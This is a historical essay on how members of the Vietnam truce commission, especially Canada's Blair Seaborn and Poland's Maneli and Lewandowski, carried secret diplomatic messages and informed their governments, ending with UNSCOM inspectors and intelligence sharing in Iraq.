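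Seaborn's information was good, considering how little he could see. He was right that Hanoi would not give in easily, and he was careful about what he did not know. But politicians used his last important report for their own purposes. Seaborn had written that Trinh refused to clarify the Four Points. Martin told the parliamentary committee that he himself read the points as preconditions for talks, and press reports presented this as Seaborn's finding. The reports embarrassed Seaborn with friendly diplomats in Hanoi, to whom he had given an accurate account. He thought they must also have lowered his standing with the North Vietnamese, who knew what Trinh had said.

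### A threat of bombing or a chance for talks?

Seaborn delivered a threat, but not the ultimatum that some American officials wanted to send. He told Pham Van Dong in June that the United States might carry the war to the North, and he repeated the warning in August, after the United States had begun to do so.

In May, Lodge had proposed that South Vietnamese aircraft bomb a target in the North before Seaborn arrived, if there were a serious enough terrorist attack. The State Department replied that it would be difficult to ask the Canadians to tell Hanoi "that they will be punished", partly because the Canadians might ask what the American plans were. On 1 June another official, Joseph Mendenhall, drafted a much tougher message that gave Hanoi one week to stop the fighting in the South, or American air and naval attacks would begin. If Hanoi complied, it would get food aid, trade and diplomatic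 recognition, and American forces would shrink within a year to 350 advisers. Mendenhall advised against showing the draft to the Canadian government before Seaborn had made his first soundings.

The draft contained the harshest threat and the only detailed concessions. The messages Seaborn delivered were vaguer about both. A North Vietnamese leader who wanted to explore a deal would have found little in them to discuss beyond a comparison with Poland and Yugoslavia.

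How much Pearson accepted is less certain. He met Johnson in New York on 28 May 1964. Two days later George Ball, the acting Secretary of State, cabled Saigon that Pearson had great reservations about nuclear weapons but thought careful "iron bomb attacks" on selected targets would be "a different thing". According to Ball, Pearson said he would personally understand such attacks if the messages sent through Canada failed to reduce North Vietnamese aggression.

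Delworth found almost nothing about the conversation in Canadian files and could neither confirm nor deny a newspaper's claim that Pearson "went along with USA bombing". He thought Johnson was more likely to have mentioned bombing as one option in May than to have announced a policy he did not adopt until the following February. That is a sensible reading of what Johnson said, but it does not refute Ball's account of Pearson's answer. Ball was writing privately within two days, and he recorded Pearson's reservation about nuclear weapons as well as his support, which makes the report more believable. Pearson probably accepted limited bombing as a possible last step. He did not approve a plan, and by April 1965 he was publicly suggesting a pause in the bombing.

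Seaborn was never sure whether Washington had meant the first message to start peace talks or to prepare the way for escalation. Donaghy thinks the later messages were clearly meant to justify a growing American combat role. A cable Lodge sent in May, before the first visit, supports this view. He argued that if military action against the North ever became public, the United States would be in a strong moral position because it would have "a record to show" that it had given Ho Chi Minh fair warning. Lodge was one ambassador and did not decide the policy, but Johnson used Seaborn's report in much this way in June 1965, and in November Rusk cited the Canadian visits as evidence that Hanoi had not wanted peace.

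The historian Pierre Asselin doubts that a chance for peace existed. In *We Don't Want a Munich*, an article based on Vietnamese, Western and Bulgarian documents, he argues that Hanoi saw diplomacy as a weapon for winning allies and isolating the Americans. North Vietnamese leaders thought that agreeing to talks would look weak when they could not yet get the terms they wanted. He finds no "lost chance" for peace between 1965 and 1968.

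Asselin cites Andrew Preston's 2004 essay on the Canadian missions, "Missions Impossible", for the point that Hanoi professed willingness to hold talks without promising to negotiate. On that reading, a more skilful messenger would have made little difference. Preston's distinction between talks and negotiations fits Pham Van Dong's behaviour in August 1964, when he rejected everything in the message but wanted Seaborn to come back.

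The period Asselin studies begins after Seaborn's most promising meeting, so his findings do not settle what Hanoi wanted in June 1964. If there was an opening, it was then, before the Tonkin raids, when the prime minister was calm, set out terms and invited another conversation. But his terms began with American withdrawal, which Washington was not considering except in Mendenhall's unsent draft. The best Vietnamese source for Hanoi's private view is probably a history of the secret contacts by Luu Van Loi and Nguyen Anh Vu. The chapter *International Peace Initiatives* describes it as drawing selectively on North Vietnam's internal records.

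The channel may even have encouraged Hanoi to hold out. In August 1964 Seaborn suspected that the North Vietnamese wanted it kept open in case the Americans became desperate for a way out. The following June he warned Ottawa that repeated requests to pass messages might give Hanoi the false impression that they had. Each side understood that the other was determined, but *Settlement of the Conflict* attributes the failure to their disagreement about what American military power could achieve, which messages could hardly change.

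### The Pentagon Papers and the charge of complicity

In November 1965 the Americans asked to publicise Seaborn's work, to answer reports that they had ignored U Thant's efforts. Ottawa reluctantly agreed, on condition that the Americans present the visits as a purely Canadian effort and not disclose that he had carried messages for them. Martin had likewise told parliament that the fifth visit was an expression of Canadian concern. This was partly true, but he had left out the American message, which was the main reason for the trips.

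When newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers in June 1971, that omission became a serious political problem. Donaghy writes that many Canadians had turned against the war by then and saw the mission as proof of Canadian complicity, a charge he considers unjustified. The House of Commons debates of that month are the best place to check how ministers answered it. Ministers had little in their own files to challenge the American account of Pearson's talk with Johnson, since Delworth found so little when he searched two years later.

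Ratcliffe's 2009 thesis on relations between the two countries, *The Eternal Diplomat and the Reluctant Warrior*, traces the complicity charge to a 1973 book by the journalist Charles Taylor. Preston criticised the book for its lack of documentary evidence. Victor Levant, a political scientist, made a more academic case in 1986 and tied Canadian policy to economic interests. Douglas Ross argued that Ottawa accommodated Washington in the hope of restraining it. Ratcliffe considers Canada's Vietnam policy a failure, but not a moral failure.

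The evidence on the Seaborn missions supports part of the complicity charge. Canada knowingly helped the United States deliver threats, and according to at least one American record, Pearson accepted that the United States might act on them. Canada also cut parts of the August message, pushed for more substance and repeatedly tried to move the Americans towards negotiation. It had little success because, although it could refuse to carry a message, it could not make Washington improve it.

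### Did the messenger role compromise the ICSC?

The messenger role affected Canada's work on the commission even before Seaborn arrived. At the April meeting in Ottawa, Pearson agreed that Seaborn and his staff should try harder to draw the Poles away from supporting North Vietnam, although he doubted it would do much good. Trying to win over another delegation was normal on the ICSC, but here Pearson was agreeing to a request from the United States, whose own forces were helping one of the supervised parties.

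Pham Van Dong seems to have seen an opportunity too. At the end of the June conversation he said he was very glad to have the Canadians on the commission, then advised Seaborn not to put too many items on its agenda or give himself too much work. This was probably half a joke, but it was also a hint from a government to its supervisor, at a time when Canada badly wanted the prime minister's goodwill.

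Canada did not take the hint, and in autumn 1964 it pressed the Indians harder than before for findings on North Vietnamese subversion in the South. When the ICSC reported on the American air strikes in February 1965, Canada attached a minority statement about the North's conduct. About two weeks later, Seaborn was back in Hanoi with an American message. Delworth acknowledges that critics could call this a "double game", but he believed that the North Vietnamese understood and even respected it because they knew where Canada stood. The record partly supports him, since Canada did not soften its criticism of Hanoi to protect the channel, but this does little to answer the complaint that its commissioner was too close to Washington.

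Seaborn's role as messenger was also a secondary reason for Canada to stay on the commission, whose inspections no longer achieved much. Many Canadian officials thought the ICSC had become useless, and in September 1964 Seaborn himself leaned towards withdrawal. Shortly before, he had pointed out that leaving would cut off Canada's access to Hanoi and that Ottawa would have to consult the Americans first. Martin decided to stay, mainly because he wanted a voice in the peace conference he expected. He also said he was anxious to keep open one of the few Western channels to Hanoi.

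The worst setback to inspection in these years came in February 1965, when, Ratcliffe reports, Hanoi expelled the ICSC's fixed teams. Seaborn's role as a messenger probably did not cause it. The American air strikes began that month, and his role did not become public until June. By February, Pham Van Dong had known about the role for eight months and had twice welcomed it. If he had thought a commissioner could not both carry messages and supervise a truce, he could have sent Seaborn away in June 1964.

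In March 1966, Canada sent Chester Ronning, a retired diplomat with long experience of China, to Hanoi as its special representative, and told the North Vietnamese not to treat his visit as a continuation of Seaborn's assignment. According to Delworth in the University of Toronto's *First Ronning Mission*, Ronning had been to Washington to learn the American position but carried no American message. Pham Van Dong met him for two hours and, under persistent questioning, said that some form of preliminary talks could begin if the United States stopped bombing the North "unconditionally and for good". This was a more specific proposal than Seaborn had ever brought back. The Americans took weeks to consider it, Ronning arranged to return in June, and neither mission brought the two sides closer. The March mission was not fully separate from the ICSC, since Commissioner Victor Moore made the arrangements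 and travelled with Ronning, and in Saigon the Canadians presented the trip as commission business. But Ronning did not have to return to judging North Vietnam's conduct after his talks, as Seaborn did after every visit.

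## What did the Polish and Indian delegations in Vietnam report, and which messages did they carry?

The Polish delegation to the ICSC planned its tactics with North Vietnamese officials, slowed investigations that might have embarrassed them and reported to Warsaw on politics in Saigon. By 1963 the Soviet Union, which had no embassy in South Vietnam, depended heavily on these reports. Polish military intelligence kept files on officers posted to the commission, but it is not yet clear whether it used them as spies, as it had used officers in Korea.

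Two Polish commissioners also took part in secret diplomacy. Mieczysław Maneli met the South Vietnamese president's brother in 1963 without Warsaw's permission. In 1966 Janusz Lewandowski came close to arranging direct talks between the United States and North Vietnam. India's delegate encouraged contacts between the two Vietnams. North Vietnam accused him of serving American policy, but his own proposals make that accusation hard to believe.

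### Helping North Vietnam with the inspectors

The best evidence of Polish help for Hanoi comes from the first winter, when hundreds of thousands of northerners wanted to use their right to move south. Nearly 10,000 of them gathered in October 1954 at Phat Diem, a Catholic district. An ICSC team went there on 27 November to check whether anyone who still wanted to leave could get a travel permit. A crowd blocked the team's way on the first day, but the team reported little wrong.

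The Canadian officer on the team added in his own comments that local officials walked ahead of the inspectors and held people back, and that armed guards pushed a nun back into a building when she tried to approach. He recognised one young protester several times in different clothes, once dressed as an official.

The Polish deputy representative reported to Warsaw on how his delegation had handled the Phat Diem case. According to Słowiak, who found the report in the Polish foreign ministry's archives, the Poles blamed local officials for the trouble over permits in order to protect the government in Hanoi. They persuaded the Indians, and the ICSC gave the North only a mild reminder of its duties.

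Delay was more serious at Pakha than at Phat Diem, where people had lost time and perhaps their chance to leave. The French asked the ICSC to protect 4,000 men of their former irregular units, whom the North Vietnamese army was attacking. The Poles wrote in their own report that they had raised doubt after doubt about the facts and the legal articles to give their friends time to "liquidate the band".

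North Vietnamese officials could also delay a team themselves. They held up an inspection of the coastal town of Ba Lang until 3 January 1955, and armed guards then kept the team about 40 kilometres away until 8 January. By then the army had ended a stand-off with the townspeople and arrested more than 200 of them. The ICSC criticised the North for this, but the Polish member got the team to blame the French as well, because a French ship had been nearby.

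The Poles advised the North Vietnamese as well as protecting them. Maneli, the delegation's legal adviser in those years, recalled attending special conferences with provincial and district authorities. He said he went as a representative of the Polish communist party and a specialist in international law, not as the delegation's adviser. Even so, the North Vietnamese officials were getting advice on the Geneva agreement from a member of a delegation that was supposed to supervise them. Sherwood Lett, the first head of the Canadian delegation, suspected this in December 1954, and the Polish files confirm it.

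India's vote limited what the Poles could do. According to Słowiak's *Working with the Enemy* (2014), they usually gave way when the Indians supported a Canadian demand for a quick inspection. At the first conference in New Delhi, the Poles also wanted their own radio link with Warsaw but dropped the idea rather than quarrel with their hosts.

The Polish delegation was weaker than the Canadians realised. Its uniforms fell apart after a few washes, and few of its officers spoke English or French. Warsaw had sent officers one or two ranks below their foreign colleagues, so a Polish captain might sit on a team with a Canadian major and an Indian colonel. Some deferred too readily to these senior colleagues, and the delegation sent several home for signing "politically incorrect reports". Przemysław Ogrodziński, who led the delegation, had to borrow money from the Viet Minh government, one of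 the two parties he was there to supervise.

### Orders from Moscow, or a free hand?

Historians disagree about how closely Moscow directed the Polish delegation. *Rola PRL w Międzynarodowej Komisji Nadzoru i Kontroli w Wietnamie* (Kieć, 2019), a study of Poland's part in the commission, describes a delegation that followed guidelines drawn up in Moscow and played a role the Soviets had assigned to it. Słowiak, however, finds that the Polish ambassadors made most decisions on the spot. When Ogrodziński gave civilians military ranks without permission, Warsaw only asked him to stop.

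The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A government can set the aim and leave the tactics to its ambassador, and both historians agree that the aim was to protect North Vietnam. Their evidence also comes from different times, since Słowiak's best examples of improvisation date from 1954 and Kieć says the process began in May 1955. On 25 May, the Soviet ambassador in Warsaw passed on a "request" from Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov for information from the delegation about communist guerrillas in South Vietnam.

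Molotov's request was an intelligence requirement, much like the ones Canadian officials drew up for Vietnam. It is odd that he had to ask Poland about guerrillas on his own side. Hanoi may have been telling Moscow little about them, or Molotov may have wanted a second opinion.

By 1963 the Soviets felt uninformed. North Vietnam was moving closer to China, which was quarrelling with the Soviet Union. Gnoinska's *Poland and Vietnam, 1963*, a study based on newly opened Polish files, quotes Suren Tovmassian, the Soviet ambassador in Hanoi, as telling Maneli that December, "We are isolated." Tovmassian called Maneli the Soviets' only source of substantial information. The same month, an official in Moscow told Polish diplomats that Poland and the world press were the only sources the Soviets had on South Vietnam. The delegation was therefore helping Moscow follow its ally North Vietnam as well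 as the South.

### What Hanoi wanted from its Polish friends

In May 1963, Maneli (1963), in *Secret Telegram from Maneli (Saigon) to Spasowski (Warsaw)*, reported on talks in Hanoi with Prime Minister Pham Van Dong, the current and previous foreign ministers, and Tovmassian. The Poles and the North Vietnamese agreed that the ICSC should stay largely inactive, and that the Poles would raise American intervention from time to time, even if they did not follow it through.

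The North Vietnamese particularly liked how Maneli had handled a chemical weapons complaint about American defoliants. They could use the case for propaganda. It also embarrassed the Canadians and Indians, who were waiting for legal advice from home, and made it harder for them to raise subjects that suited them. Asking the ICSC to investigate defoliants was not improper, but the government under supervision was helping a supervisor plan how to use the complaint to keep other matters off the agenda.

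Hanoi also wanted Maneli to sound out people in Saigon. It expected more foreign diplomats and South Vietnamese officials to approach the Poles as relations between Saigon and Washington worsened. Pham Van Dong and the foreign minister, Xuan Thuy, told him what they wanted him to stress in these conversations. The Chinese ambassador was especially keen on the plan. Maneli promised only to report the new tasks to Warsaw and wait for instructions.

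Warsaw replied cautiously in early June. In a cable quoted by Gnoinska, the foreign ministry told Maneli to stay within the commission's work despite pressure from the Vietnamese, and not to take up "any mediating roles". He could tell Hanoi, Poland's ally, what the embassies in Saigon were thinking, preferably by word of mouth, but he was to make clear that this was a favour and not a duty. Ottawa had given Blair Seaborn's predecessor a similar warning a few months earlier.

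### Reports on the Canadians and on Saigon

The Poles had expected the Canadians to act as American agents and were puzzled when they did not seem to. Ogrodziński reported in September 1954 that he could see no pro-American tendencies in them, which he found "extremely interesting". He assumed that American agencies were operating among the Canadians in secret. He was partly right, since Canada had offered two months earlier to share its information with Washington, but it did so through ordinary diplomatic reports rather than hidden American agents.

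His tone changed as the dispute over refugees grew. By early 1955 the Polish reports described freedom of movement as the Canadians' "main war machine" and complained that the Canadians were becoming more aggressive. The Polish foreign ministry had also worried that Canadian and Indian officers, who shared a language and often a background in British military service, would become too friendly off duty.

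Canadians and Poles got along better socially than either government expected. Polish officers remembered their Canadian colleagues as pleasant company, and recalled watching films, listening to music and drinking with them. The Poles also had to keep an eye on one another. Słowiak notes that translators usually went with the officers partly for this reason and partly because the officers spoke foreign languages poorly.

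Friendship did not make the inspections more honest. Polish officers claimed they could not tell where the weapons in communist guerrillas' caches had been made. Canadians in the demilitarised zone said the jets heading north were too high to identify as American.

Much of what Maneli reported about the South came from other diplomats. His main informants included French ambassador Roger Lalouette, Italian ambassador Giovanni D'Orlandi, and Ramchundur Goburdhun, who headed the Indian delegation. In October 1963 he sent Warsaw a long assessment of the Buddhist protests, the quarrel between Washington and Saigon, and French and North Vietnamese policy. In December the North Vietnamese thanked him for his information about the November coup in Saigon. Maneli was reporting to his own government and sharing information with allies, and Gnoinska does not describe any secret agents involved in this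 work.

Warsaw also used its officers' reports to check what Hanoi told it. Poles were serving on both sides of the 17th parallel, so Polish leaders had their own information about the victories North Vietnam claimed. They rarely voiced their doubts, but in 1969 the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, told a North Vietnamese visitor that his figure for American losses was too high.

### Did the Polish delegation include spies?

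The Poles probably also spied under cover in Vietnam, but this is much less well documented than in Korea, where historians have used the intelligence service's files on its own officers. Canada feared from the start that the Poles would use the ICSC to spy on the South, a reasonable fear given what Poland was already doing in Korea.

The Institute of National Remembrance (IPN) now holds the records of the Second Directorate, Polish military intelligence. *Teczka nr 4* contains special orders of 1961 that sent officers to the delegation in Vietnam. *Teczka nr 097/75*, from the Directorate's personnel department, lists candidates for the Indochina commission and includes plans for rotating them. *Teczka nr 37/66* contains 306 pages of 1966 reports on the commissions in Vietnam, Korea and Laos.

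The Directorate evidently helped to choose officers for Vietnam and kept the commission's reports. That is a strong reason to suspect espionage, but the Directorate might have done the same if it simply handled many of the army's foreign postings. The next step would be to compare the names in the 1961 orders with the Directorate's personnel files and the officers' reports from Saigon. Evidence that the Directorate gave the officers secret tasks, or paid informants through them, would confirm espionage.

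A similar difficulty arises with the commission that replaced the ICSC in 1973. IPN's *Sprawozdania z pracy kontrwywiadowczej w Międzynarodowej Komisji Kontroli i Nadzoru* is a file of reports on Polish counter-intelligence work within that commission in South Vietnam. Counter-intelligence officers mainly protect their own side from foreign spies and watch for defectors, so the file alone does not show that Poles were spying on South Vietnam.

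### Why Warsaw told Maneli not to mediate

Poland had tried to start peace talks itself just before Maneli took over the delegation in 1963. On 21 January its foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, and an aide, Jerzy Michałowski, met John Kenneth Galbraith, the US ambassador to India, in New Delhi. They discussed a liberal government in Saigon to replace President Ngo Dinh Diem, a six-month truce and the withdrawal of American troops. The model was Laos, which the great powers had agreed to neutralise the year before.

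Each side later said the other had started the conversation. Galbraith wrote in his journal that the Poles asked to see him and proposed a new government, and that he improvised an answer without instructions. Michałowski recalled that Galbraith proposed the truce as his own idea. The Soviets, whom Michałowski briefed in Moscow, took it as an American overture and thought it worth exploiting.

Hanoi answered in March that the time was not right for a conference, but agreed that Poland should keep probing American intentions. President Kennedy had also wanted Galbraith to pursue the matter. Gnoinska could not establish that the Poles ever met Galbraith again, so Poland and the United States may both have been waiting for a conversation that neither arranged. The Soviets lost interest as their relations with Hanoi worsened. Poland also became more cautious, which led to its June instruction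 to Maneli.

### Maneli's meeting with Ngo Dinh Nhu

Ngo Dinh Nhu was President Diem's brother and closest adviser, and ran the secret police. In the summer of 1963, the Diem government's violent treatment of Buddhist protesters badly damaged its relations with Washington. Lalouette, D'Orlandi and Goburdhun all wanted Maneli to meet Nhu. Lalouette in particular hoped for a settlement through Maneli, because people in Saigon assumed that a Polish commissioner had close ties with Hanoi's leaders.

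By the end of May, Maneli already had a message to deliver. He told Warsaw that Xuan Thuy wanted "those interested in the South" to know that Hanoi favoured cultural exchanges and trade of northern coal for southern rice before any political settlement. In Maneli's account, Xuan Thuy did not name Diem or Nhu.

Nhu greeted Maneli warmly at a reception on 25 August and invited him to talk. Maneli did not cable Warsaw until noon on Friday, 30 August, and did not mark the message urgent. A clerk in Warsaw finished deciphering it at 6.15 on Monday evening, and a second cable fifteen minutes later. In the second, Maneli said he would see Nhu in a few hours, but the meeting was over by the time Warsaw could read it.

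Maneli said afterwards that he had taken Warsaw's silence as consent. That is hard to accept, because he had chosen a slow way to ask. His cable of 29 May had taken about a day and a half to reach a reader in Warsaw, so he must have known that a message sent on Friday might not get an answer by Monday. He also told Warsaw that he had reported the invitation "immediately", which was untrue unless an earlier cable is missing. His better excuse was that Tovmassian had advised him to go, but Tovmassian may have been speaking only for himself, and Maneli already had a written order not to mediate.

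In his report on the meeting of 2 September, Maneli described Nhu as cautious and suspicious. Nhu did most of the talking, and they touched only briefly on President de Gaulle's recent call for an independent, unified Vietnam free of foreign influence. Maneli thought Nhu was vague because he still hoped to repair relations with the Americans. Maneli did not report offering his services or receiving anything from Nhu to take to Hanoi.

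Nhu's story became more dramatic each time he repeated it. That same day he told the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, that Maneli had asked what he might report to Pham Van Dong and that he had answered, "Nothing." On 6 September he told the CIA that Maneli had claimed Pham Van Dong's authority to act as an intermediary and was available to Nhu day and night. He later told the American columnist Joseph Alsop that Pham Van Dong had begged him to open negotiations, and Alsop published the story on 18 September. Nhu had an obvious motive to exaggerate, because the Americans might treat his family better if they feared the family would make a deal with Hanoi.

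Warsaw was furious and told Maneli to deny the story publicly. On 27 September it reminded him that Nhu was using him in a "Paris-Washington-Saigon game". The North Vietnamese were pleased with the meeting and wanted him to stay in touch with Nhu, but Maneli refused in early October. He told reporters that he had conveyed nothing to Nhu.

Gnoinska concludes that Warsaw did not authorise the meeting and that Maneli was more of a messenger than a mediator. The cables firmly support the first conclusion. The second is less certain, because Maneli had good reason to leave out of his cables anything he had been told not to do. The CIA also heard about his ambitions from someone other than Nhu. On 30 August, an unnamed source said that Maneli had asked him several times to tell Nhu that Maneli could carry messages to Pham Van Dong. The source may have been wrong, but he spoke before the private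 meeting, so he could not have been repeating Nhu's account of it.

Maneli may also have passed the trade proposal to Nhu. According to the CIA, Nhu said Maneli had suggested that the South sell rice and beer to the North in return for coal, which is close to what Xuan Thuy had said in May. Nhu could have heard the idea from the French or directly from Hanoi. But in his memoirs, published after he moved to the United States, Maneli acknowledges that he relayed information about economic and cultural exchanges, so his denial to reporters was probably too broad.

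Maneli later claimed a larger role, writing in a 1975 newspaper article that in the spring of 1963 Diem and Nhu had secretly asked him, through Lalouette, to explore a peaceful settlement with Hanoi. Gnoinska's Polish documents do not support this, and the newspaper article omits his private meeting with Nhu. The cables are better evidence than an article he wrote twelve years later, even though he may have hidden things from his superiors.

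The meeting had more effect in Washington than in Hanoi. On 13 September Lodge asked the Secretary of State how the United States should respond if Nhu told the Americans to leave while he was negotiating with the North. Robert Miller, who worked at the American embassy, later wrote that Nhu's possible contacts with Hanoi became "an important secondary factor" in the decision not to stop a coup. South Vietnamese generals overthrew the government on 1 November and killed both brothers. Maneli's private visit, and the stories Nhu told about it, made the Americans a little more willing to see a government under the commission's supervision fall, though they already wanted a change of government and Maneli did not cause the coup.

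The new government in Saigon then used the rumours to justify the coup and threatened Poland's place on the ICSC. The British ambassador intervened with the South Vietnamese foreign minister to stop the accusations. He also told Maneli that mediation between the governments would have been consistent with the Geneva agreement. Maneli replied that he had not mediated.

### India, the chair that wanted a deal

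India's delegate, Goburdhun, also carried ideas between the two sides. In March 1963, just before Maneli went to Hanoi, Goburdhun told him that the North and the guerrillas should give Diem some respite. In return, he said, Diem had promised to get rid of the Americans himself and adopt India's policy of non-alignment. Goburdhun suggested direct contacts in New Delhi, where both Vietnams had representatives. He also warned that if the guerrillas fought harder, the United States was ready to destroy entire areas of the country.

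Maneli passed at least part of this on. He reminded Pham Van Dong of Goburdhun's view that the Americans would leave only if they could save face. Pham Van Dong agreed and said the Poles would surely find "some intelligent formula". Goburdhun was also close to Nhu's family, and Nhu told the CIA that Goburdhun and D'Orlandi had persuaded him to see Maneli. Maneli thought, probably rightly, that Goburdhun was too impressed by the brothers' promises. By September, with more at stake, Nhu would not commit himself to anything.

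The Indian government was less enthusiastic. Ogrodziński, by now Poland's ambassador to India, reported in March 1963 that Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru would have liked to leave Vietnam and let China and the United States face each other there. India and China had fought a border war the previous autumn. Earlier in 1962, India had voted with Canada to condemn Hanoi's support for subversion in the South. The same ICSC majority had also criticised Saigon's military ties with the United States, but Hanoi had reason to think India was no longer on its side.

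On 22 November 1963 Colonel Ha Van Lau of North Vietnam's liaison mission formally complained to the Poles in Hanoi. *Secret Telegram from Chodorek (Hanoi) to Morski (Warsaw)* (Chodorek, 1963), a Polish diplomat's cable, reports that Lau said the Indian delegation "executes the instructions of US policy in Southeast Asia" and accused both the Indians and the Canadians of spying. North Vietnam therefore wanted to abolish the ICSC's teams everywhere outside the demilitarised zone.

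Lau offered little to support this accusation. In Chodorek's summary, he gave no example of an American order to the Indians and named no Indian spy. The charge against the Canadians was better founded, since they were sharing what they saw with Washington. Goburdhun had asked Hanoi to spare Diem so that Diem could remove the Americans, which would have been a strange request from a man under American orders. Washington wanted the opposite by the autumn, when it was ready to see Diem go and was determined to stay in Vietnam.

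Tovmassian gave Maneli a simpler explanation for North Vietnam's proposal: Hanoi wanted to remove the posts that made it difficult to move weapons across the 17th parallel. Lau planned to give the co-chairmen of the Geneva Conference organisational and financial reasons instead of the political ones. Hanoi may also have genuinely distrusted the Indians, since Lau made his charge against them in confidence to an ally, not in a broadcast. The best test of the charge would be the Indian foreign ministry's instructions to Goburdhun and his reports home.

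Poland's deputy foreign minister, Marian Naszkowski, did not fully agree to what Hanoi asked. He thought it necessary to keep the ICSC and suggested giving up perhaps two or three teams as a gesture. A Soviet official thought that even putting the question on the agenda could harm North Vietnam. Hanoi still expelled the fixed teams in February 1965. Its complaint of November 1963 is further evidence that Blair Seaborn's work as a messenger did not cause the expulsion, since Hanoi already wanted the teams gone seven months before his first visit.

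### Marigold: the meeting that never took place

Janusz Lewandowski, who headed the Polish delegation in 1966, had the support from Warsaw that Maneli had lacked. At the end of June he returned from Hanoi and told D'Orlandi that he had a specific peace offer from the North Vietnamese. D'Orlandi took it to Lodge. Hanoi would not insist on immediate reunification or on socialism in the South. It wanted the National Liberation Front to take part in negotiations and the bombing to stop. The Americans gave the channel the code name Marigold.

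There was little diplomatic progress over the summer, as American aircraft began to attack oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong. In November, Lewandowski, Lodge and D'Orlandi resumed their secret meetings in Saigon. The main obstacle was that Hanoi refused to make military concessions in exchange for an end to the bombing, and the Americans now offered a way around it. The United States would stop bombing first, and after a short interval both sides would reduce their military activity under a private understanding reached beforehand, so that Hanoi would not appear to have made concessions in exchange.

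Lewandowski set out the American position in ten points, in his own words, and presented them to Pham Van Dong in Hanoi. The points included a neutral South Vietnam, free elections and the eventual withdrawal of American troops. On 1 December he told Lodge that if the points were accurate, an American should confirm them directly to the North Vietnamese ambassador in Warsaw. Washington agreed and gave the task to John Gronouski, its ambassador in Warsaw, with a first meeting expected on about 6 December. Washington also warned that several of the points could be interpreted in importantly different ways.

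American aircraft struck targets close to Hanoi on 2 and 4 December, in raids that had been approved in November and delayed by bad weather. In Warsaw, Gronouski had several conversations with Rapacki but never met the North Vietnamese ambassador. Rapacki complained about the raids and about the American reservation, which seemed to put the agreed points in doubt. American aircraft struck near Hanoi again on 13 and 14 December, and Rapacki told Gronouski that the North Vietnamese wanted to end the discussions. Later that month President Johnson offered to keep American bombers at least ten nautical miles from the centre of Hanoi, but the North Vietnamese did not resume the discussions.

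The historian James Hershberg argues in *Marigold: The Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam* (2012) that the United States threw away a real opportunity. Using Polish and other communist sources, he concludes that Hanoi had committed itself to talks and that Poland had the authority to arrange a meeting, which Johnson and his senior advisers had denied. He writes that a North Vietnamese official travelled to Warsaw with instructions for Hanoi's ambassador, who waited in vain for Gronouski on 6 December. He also finds that Johnson let the mid-December raids go ahead against the advice of some of his officials.

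Doubters can no longer make a strong case that Poland lacked authority, but they have a better case that the talks would have achieved little. Hanoi agreed to hear the Americans confirm a Polish diplomat's summary of the American position, but Washington had already said that it read parts of the summary differently. If Pierre Asselin is right that Hanoi used diplomacy mainly as a weapon, the ambassadors could easily have met in Warsaw and repeated what their governments had said in public.

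Hershberg's evidence shows that the two governments lost a chance to talk, but not that they lost a chance for peace. Talks alone might have been valuable, since direct discussions did not begin until May 1968, in Paris, and most of the Americans who died in the war died after December 1966. The raids were not the only reason for the failure. Gronouski could have met the ambassador on 6 December, before the second round of raids on Hanoi, if the Poles and the Americans had arranged it promptly.

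Lewandowski's post on the ICSC was essential to Marigold because it let him travel between Saigon and Hanoi and gave him a reason to see both Lodge and Pham Van Dong. He also had much less inspection work to compromise than Maneli had, because Hanoi had expelled the fixed teams almost two years earlier. By the time of Marigold, the commissioners' access to both capitals was more useful to the governments at war than anything their remaining inspectors could report.

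## Did later inspectorates stop governments from using inspectors as informants?

The first later inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), did not stop governments from using inspectors as informants. UNSCOM, which began disarming Iraq in 1991, had a single chairman and no national delegations, but governments lent it most of its inspectors and much of its equipment. In January 1999 American officials admitted keeping intelligence from an eavesdropping operation that UNSCOM inspectors had started. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM, hired most of its own staff and barred intelligence from flowing back to governments. There is no well-documented case of the same abuse at UNMOVIC, but its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months. The permanent chemical and nuclear inspectorates have similar rules, yet since 2025 Iran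 has accused the head of the nuclear inspectorate of working with Israel.

### Inspectors on loan to UNSCOM

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM after the Gulf War to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's chairmen were Rolf Ekéus of Sweden until 1997 and then Richard Butler of Australia. They had a right to immediate and unrestricted access, which put them in a much stronger position than the commissioners in Korea and Vietnam.

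Most of UNSCOM's staff were inspectors on loan from governments that still employed and paid them. Ewen Buchanan, its spokesman, said in a Yale-UN Oral History (2001) interview that "like most of the people, I was provided by a supporting government", in his case through the British Foreign Office. Charles Duelfer, the deputy chairman, says in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that he was on loan from the US State Department.

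Ekéus tried to keep these people loyal to the UN. He told the Washington Post that American team leaders had reported directly to Washington during an inspection in 1991 and that he had stopped this (Gellman, 1999). He also said that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal their findings to their governments, according to the Boston Globe (Lynch, 1999). But on 7 January 1999 a senior American official told reporters that the Americans on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM and that "afterwards, of course," Washington debriefed them. If Ekéus and the official were both right, the US government was routinely asking its people to break their contracts.

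UNSCOM needed help from intelligence services, so it could not keep its distance from them. It asked member states for help in 1992, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with a crew and gave it satellite photographs. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), some forty other countries also contributed, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer as one of its experts.

The need grew in 1995, when General Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization moved and concealed the weapons, and also guarded President Saddam Hussein. An inspector who listened to their radios to find hidden missiles would also hear about the president's security. That information was irrelevant to UNSCOM's task but of great interest to governments that wanted him out of power.

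### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer on UNSCOM's staff, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders, and Ekéus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment into Iraq, mapped the frequencies that the security services used and recorded the services' coded traffic. They sent the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described this in the Washington Post of 8 January 1999. Klevnas reproduced their article in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, a mailing-list message.

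The recordings included orders to hide material and warnings that inspectors were on their way. Analysts decoded them too late to help the team on site, but UNSCOM learned from them how the concealment worked. Ekéus said he told Security Council members in early 1997 that tracking weapons might also produce information about Saddam Hussein's movements.

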